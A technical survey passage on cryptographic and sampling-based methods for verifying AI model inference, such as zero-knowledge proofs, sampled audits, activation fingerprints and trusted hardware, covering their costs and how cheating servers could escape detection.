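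### Evaluators, tampering and regulators

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 methods for governing AI systems in use. The assessment, dated September 2026, rates zero-knowledge proofs of inference "Requires R&D", meaning that key components are missing and deployment is roughly five to ten years away. Ansari's main reason for this rating is that proving takes orders of magnitude more computing than is commercially viable. None of the four providers Ansari examined (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) offered such proofs. Attestation by trusted hardware was rated "Near-term", meaning that deployment is about two to three years away.

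Ansari mentions demonstrations only for small models, but the systems of November 2026 have gone beyond these. The rating still seems right for a service that proves every reply, because FlashProve takes far more GPU time than inference and handles only short texts, and *Sable* would reveal a closed model's weights. UA.News reports that no laboratory currently plans to deploy FlashProve. But the estimate of five to ten years looks long, given how much faster provers became between 2024 and 2026. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May workshop on checking claims about AI systems, calls real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

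Outside evaluators could probably use proofs soonest, because they need them for a limited number of questions. At the measured speed, FlashProve could process one request for each of GSM8K's 1,319 problems in about 3.4 hours on one H100, if each problem and its answer fit into 1,024 tokens. *Sable* would need about 34 hours and cost $85. Ansari found that no provider cryptographically signs its evaluation results, so readers have to trust whoever reports them. Proofs would show which committed model gave the answers.

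To confirm that the public gets the same model, the evaluator would also need proofs for ordinary replies. The server must not know in advance which replies it will have to prove, or it could use the approved model only for those.

**Tamper detection** is one reason for developers themselves to want proofs. An intruder or a dishonest employee with server access might replace the model or alter its replies, and checking a proof against the published commitment would expose either change. But a proof takes much longer to produce than the reply, so a client who acts on the reply immediately would learn of the tampering too late. Because the developer holds the weights, it can also check for tampering with less computation by rerunning a sample of requests on a separate machine. A proof is more useful if the attacker might control that machine too, because the checker needs only the commitment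 and a correct verifier. Neither method detects an intruder who copies the weights without changing anything.

Regulators could require a company to prove that it serves only approved models, and could check the proof without seeing the weights or the hardware, as Enter.co describes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* lists rules that governments might agree on. Under these rules, developers would commit to all their model checkpoints with an independent body, and every system would need approval before deployment, including internal deployment. The commitments would also cover the software around the model, which a proof of inference doesn't check.

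For public services, customers could help enforce such a rule because they would notice a missing proof. But a company could run an unapproved model internally, where nobody outside would expect a proof. Valid proofs for the approved model wouldn't reveal this. The regulator would need other evidence, such as the power measurements discussed in *AViD Workshop 2026*, which may show roughly what kind of work a data centre's chips are doing.

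## Checking only part of the computation

Even the fastest full proofs take tens of times as long as the inference they cover. The server can do much less work by committing to all the intermediate values of the computation and having the verifier check a few randomly chosen steps. For each chosen step, the server either opens the values so that the verifier can recompute it, or proves that step alone. This guarantee is weaker, because the verifier will almost certainly catch a server that falsified many of the values but may miss one that falsified only a few.

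### The chance of catching a false record

Suppose a fraction s of the steps is false. A randomly chosen step is correct with probability 1 − s, so k independent choices all land on correct steps with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. The verifier therefore finds at least one false step with probability

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

For s = 0.1 and k = 50, 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005, so the verifier detects the fraud about 99.5% of the time. The formula doesn't depend on the record's length, so 50 checks work as well for a billion steps as for a thousand. *TensorCommitments* (2026) shows that choosing steps without repetition does at least as well. The probability of detection falls quickly with fewer checks. In an example from *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), 100 of a record's 1,000 blocks are false, and ten checks find a false block about 65% of the time.

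The server must not know which parts will be checked before it commits. Deriving the choice from a hash of the commitment, as in Fiat-Shamir, is risky here because the server can privately try different commitments until a false record passes. In the example with 50 checks, one false record in 194 would pass. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt for GPT-2, so a server would need about 2.4 seconds on average to find a false record that passes. Either the random choice has to come from outside after the server has committed, with only one commitment allowed per request, or the verifier needs many more samples.

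### Small changes that decide the answer

Lim and Yong tested their system on Llama-2-70B. They divide the computation into 163 chunks, about two per layer, and the server commits to the values that pass between chunks. The server always proves the first and last chunks, which tie the committed values to the prompt and the reply, plus three random chunks from the other 161.

A server could run the first half of the network correctly, replace the intermediate values with those from a different prompt, and run the second half correctly. The reply would then answer the other prompt, although only one chunk of the computation would be false. The three random checks would include that chunk with probability 3/161, or 1.9%, and 20 random checks would include it with probability 12.4%.

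Full proofs also rely on a small number of random checks, but they encode the data so that one false value changes most of it, which makes the checks likely to catch it. A plain record has no such encoding, so random checks can miss a false value. Lim and Yong note that a stronger proof for each chunk wouldn't help.

Repeated audits help if the server keeps cheating. If each audit has a 1.9% chance of catching it, 37 independent audits catch it with probability 50%, and 160 with probability 95%. Lim and Yong can pack twelve requests into one proof, which takes 6.5 times less proving time than twelve separate proofs, but the twelve requests then share one random choice, so they don't count as independent audits.

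Penalties can also compensate for a low detection rate. If a server gains g from each false reply it gets away with and pays a fine P when the verifier catches it, cheating loses money on average when

p · P > (1 − p) · g,

where p is the detection probability. For p = 3/161, the fine must be about 53 times the gain. That is easy to arrange if the gain is a fraction of a cent saved by running a smaller model. If somebody offers the server a million dollars to change one loan decision, the fine would have to be 53 million, and the server would have to be able to pay it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* argues that a single detection permanently destroys trust, which is itself a large penalty. This is more convincing for an established company than for an anonymous reseller who can reopen under another name.

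### Random paths through the network

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, from March 2026, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues have the verifier check one random path from the network's output back to its input. The server commits to every neuron's activation with a Merkle tree. The verifier picks a random output neuron, and the server opens its activation, the activations that feed into it and the weights on those connections. The verifier recomputes the neuron, picks one of its inputs at random and repeats the check there, until it reaches the network's input. Checking unrelated neurons worked less well, because two models' activations differ mainly in the late layers and a random check often picks a neuron in an early one.

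With this method, committing to the record for Llama-2-7B takes 5.8 milliseconds and verification takes 12.44 milliseconds, while a zkLLM proof takes more than six minutes. The opened data is about 3.4 MB and includes actual weights and activations, so the method isn't zero-knowledge.

Its formal security argument covers a server that runs a different model and commits to that model's real activations. The argument assumes that models with clearly different outputs also have clearly different activations, and that a random path reveals the difference. In a test on two ResNet-18 image classifiers, one trained to tell dogs from cats and the other dogs from squirrels, the average difference along a path was never below 0.070 over 176,100 paths on pictures of dogs. Between the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, the average difference grew from about 0.013 in the first block to 0.267 in the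 last. Attempts to forge activations for Llama-2-7B by gradient descent never brought the difference below 0.373 in about 3.5 million path tests.

These numbers come from comparing a layer's results on the genuine activations with its results on the substituted ones, but the verifier never sees the genuine activations. It only checks whether each claimed value follows from the claimed values before it. If a server alters one layer and computes the later layers correctly, their values will differ from the genuine ones and still pass the check. The experiments are therefore good evidence that different models produce different records, but weaker evidence that the verifier will reject a forged one.

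A server that can make arbitrary changes could run Llama-2 honestly and then raise the score of just one token out of 32,000. A random path starts at that score with probability 1/32,000. The verifier could always start at the chosen token, but the server could then alter a neuron further back. Anchuri and colleagues state that, in general, one path finds a single altered neuron with probability at most 1/N, where N is the width of the widest layer. For N = 4,096, a 95% chance of finding the neuron would take about 12,300 paths. At 3.4 MB each, they would total 42 GB, roughly three times the size of the model. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection of language models against arbitrary cheating as an open problem.

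A referee can catch even a single false neuron if two servers run the inference and at least one is honest. Both servers commit to their records, and the referee uses binary search to find the first neuron on which they disagree. This takes about 30 rounds for a billion neurons, and the referee then recomputes only that neuron. However, the method requires honest servers to produce results that match in every bit. Song reports that Verde, a system of this kind, uses reproducible operations that slow inference on a single GPU by 58 to 98%.

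### Separate proofs for each layer

Wang's *NanoZK* gives every layer its own zero-knowledge proof. As in *zkComposer*, commitments to the values that pass between layers link the proofs. If the verifier checks every layer, this is a full proof, with a soundness error of about 3 × 10⁻³⁷ for 32 layers. The proofs for a 12-layer model total about 83 kilobytes, and many machines can compute them in parallel. But Wang measured complete transformer blocks only up to a width of 128, where one block took 94 seconds on a CPU. Wang projects about 14 minutes for GPT-2 on a GPU.

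An auditor with less time can check only some of the layers. NanoZK ranks them by Fisher information, an estimate of how strongly a layer's weights affect the output. Checking the top half of GPT-2's layers covers 64.7% of the total sensitivity, compared with 54.3% for a random half. These percentages aren't detection probabilities. The server has the weights and can compute the same ranking. If the auditor always checks the top half, the server can falsify any layer in the bottom half without being caught. NanoZK presents the ranking as a way to reduce the work of checking, which requires either hiding the selection or accepting probabilistic detection. An auditor could also pick layers at random but favour the sensitive ones, so that every layer has some chance of being checked.

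Proving fewer layers reduces the work, but less than proportionally. On TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, Lim and Yong proved 7 of 47 chunks (15%) in 22% of the time it took to prove all 47. For Llama-2-70B, proving the five chunks took 1,259 seconds on a CPU server. The commitments in their design stay valid, so an auditor who becomes suspicious can demand more chunks later, up to a proof of the whole computation.

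### Sampling native floating-point inference

FlashProve-Next, which the independent researcher Song published in November 2026, samples steps from the floating-point computation that the provider ran. The prover shows in zero knowledge that each sampled step satisfies the rounding contracts described earlier.

By default, an accepted proof shows only that less than half of the computation, weighted by work, was wrong and that fewer than half of the generated tokens broke the sampling rule. Song divides the work into three pools and takes 105 samples from each. If half of a pool is wrong, all 105 samples miss the errors with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so a server that privately tries 2⁶⁴ different records has only about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of passing. Lowering both thresholds to 10% would take 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving.

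Song chose a threshold of one half to catch servers that cheat to save money. If a server routes a request to a smaller model, most of the computation is wrong. Quantizing the weights makes the matrix products wrong, and these made up 68% of the computation in Song's test.

Skipped layers were harder to catch. A server could skip every other layer and record zeros as the inputs to the skipped layers' matrix products. Those products would count as correct, because zero times any weight matrix is zero. This saved 38% of the computing, while only 0.01% of the computation counted as wrong. Song therefore also counts a step as wrong if certain steps it depends on, up to three levels back, are wrong.

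Song explicitly excludes some kinds of cheating, including small changes to the text. If a server replaces one token in a 500-token reply, such as the word "not", and continues honestly, 105 samples detect the replacement only 19% of the time, and the server can try again. Song also excludes attacks aimed at the proof's internal checks, and the skipping of earlier text that barely affects the result. With 32,768 tokens, a server that knew exactly what to skip could save 52 to 55% of the computing, or 33 to 37% if the record includes one more value per attention head.

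Even with sampling, these proofs still take much longer than inference. For a model with 0.6 billion weights and a sequence of 152 tokens, a proof with 315 samples took 3,878 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as inference. A newer version, which uses 153 samples and needs a random number from outside, took 570 seconds on a larger GPU, about 100 times as long as inference. Much of the work goes into hiding the model and checking the rounding inside the proof. To limit the total computation, Song suggests proving about 1% of replies.

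### Fingerprints and trusted hardware

Activation fingerprints also require very little work from the server. In *TOPLOC*, the server sends 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, computed from the model's intermediate activations. The verifier runs the model over the finished text, which is much faster than generating it, and checks that the results match within a tolerance. In the team's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. But the verifier needs the weights and the full text, including any hidden prompt, and a customer of a closed model has neither.

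Trusted hardware avoids this requirement because the chip signs a statement about the software it ran. Song cites a slowdown of 2.9% on an H100 with 64 simultaneous requests and 15.4% with a single request. The client then has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and trust that nobody has extracted secrets from the chip.

| Method | What the verifier needs | What it relies on | One false step |
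|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof | Weight commitment | Cryptography | Almost certainly caught |
| Sampled checks | Weight commitment | Cryptography and unpredictable samples | Usually missed |
| Fingerprint | Weights and full text | The verifier's own run of the model | May fall within the tolerance |
| Trusted hardware | The chip maker's public keys | The chip maker and the chip's defences | Prevented if the chip is secure |

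### Single answers and routine audits

Full proofs are most useful when a single answer matters a great deal, such as a loan decision or a security finding that others will act on, because the client can't wait for 160 audits and a cheating server needs to change only one word. A 4,096-token *Sable* proof costs 6.4 cents, which is negligible for such a decision.

Sampled checks suit a provider that serves millions of cheap replies. Such a provider would be tempted to cheat mainly to save computing, and it can't save much without falsifying a large part of the record or many replies. Committing to the record can take only milliseconds. A provider with a reputation to lose also has reason to avoid even a small risk of being caught on each reply.

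An auditor can also sample whole requests. *IMMACULATE* (2026) points out that the number of audits needed depends on how often the server cheats, not on how many requests it handles. If it cheats on 10% of requests and each check detects a false reply only 1% of the time, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching it. With full proofs, which detect practically every false reply, 29 audits give the same chance. At *Sable*'s price, those 29 proofs would cost less than two dollars in total.

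The server doesn't have to commit to a record for these audits, because the reply it has already delivered binds it. It must serve the integer model, and it must not know in advance which replies the auditor will pick. A random audit would almost certainly miss a single false reply among a million, so a client who depends on one particular answer should ask for a proof of that answer.
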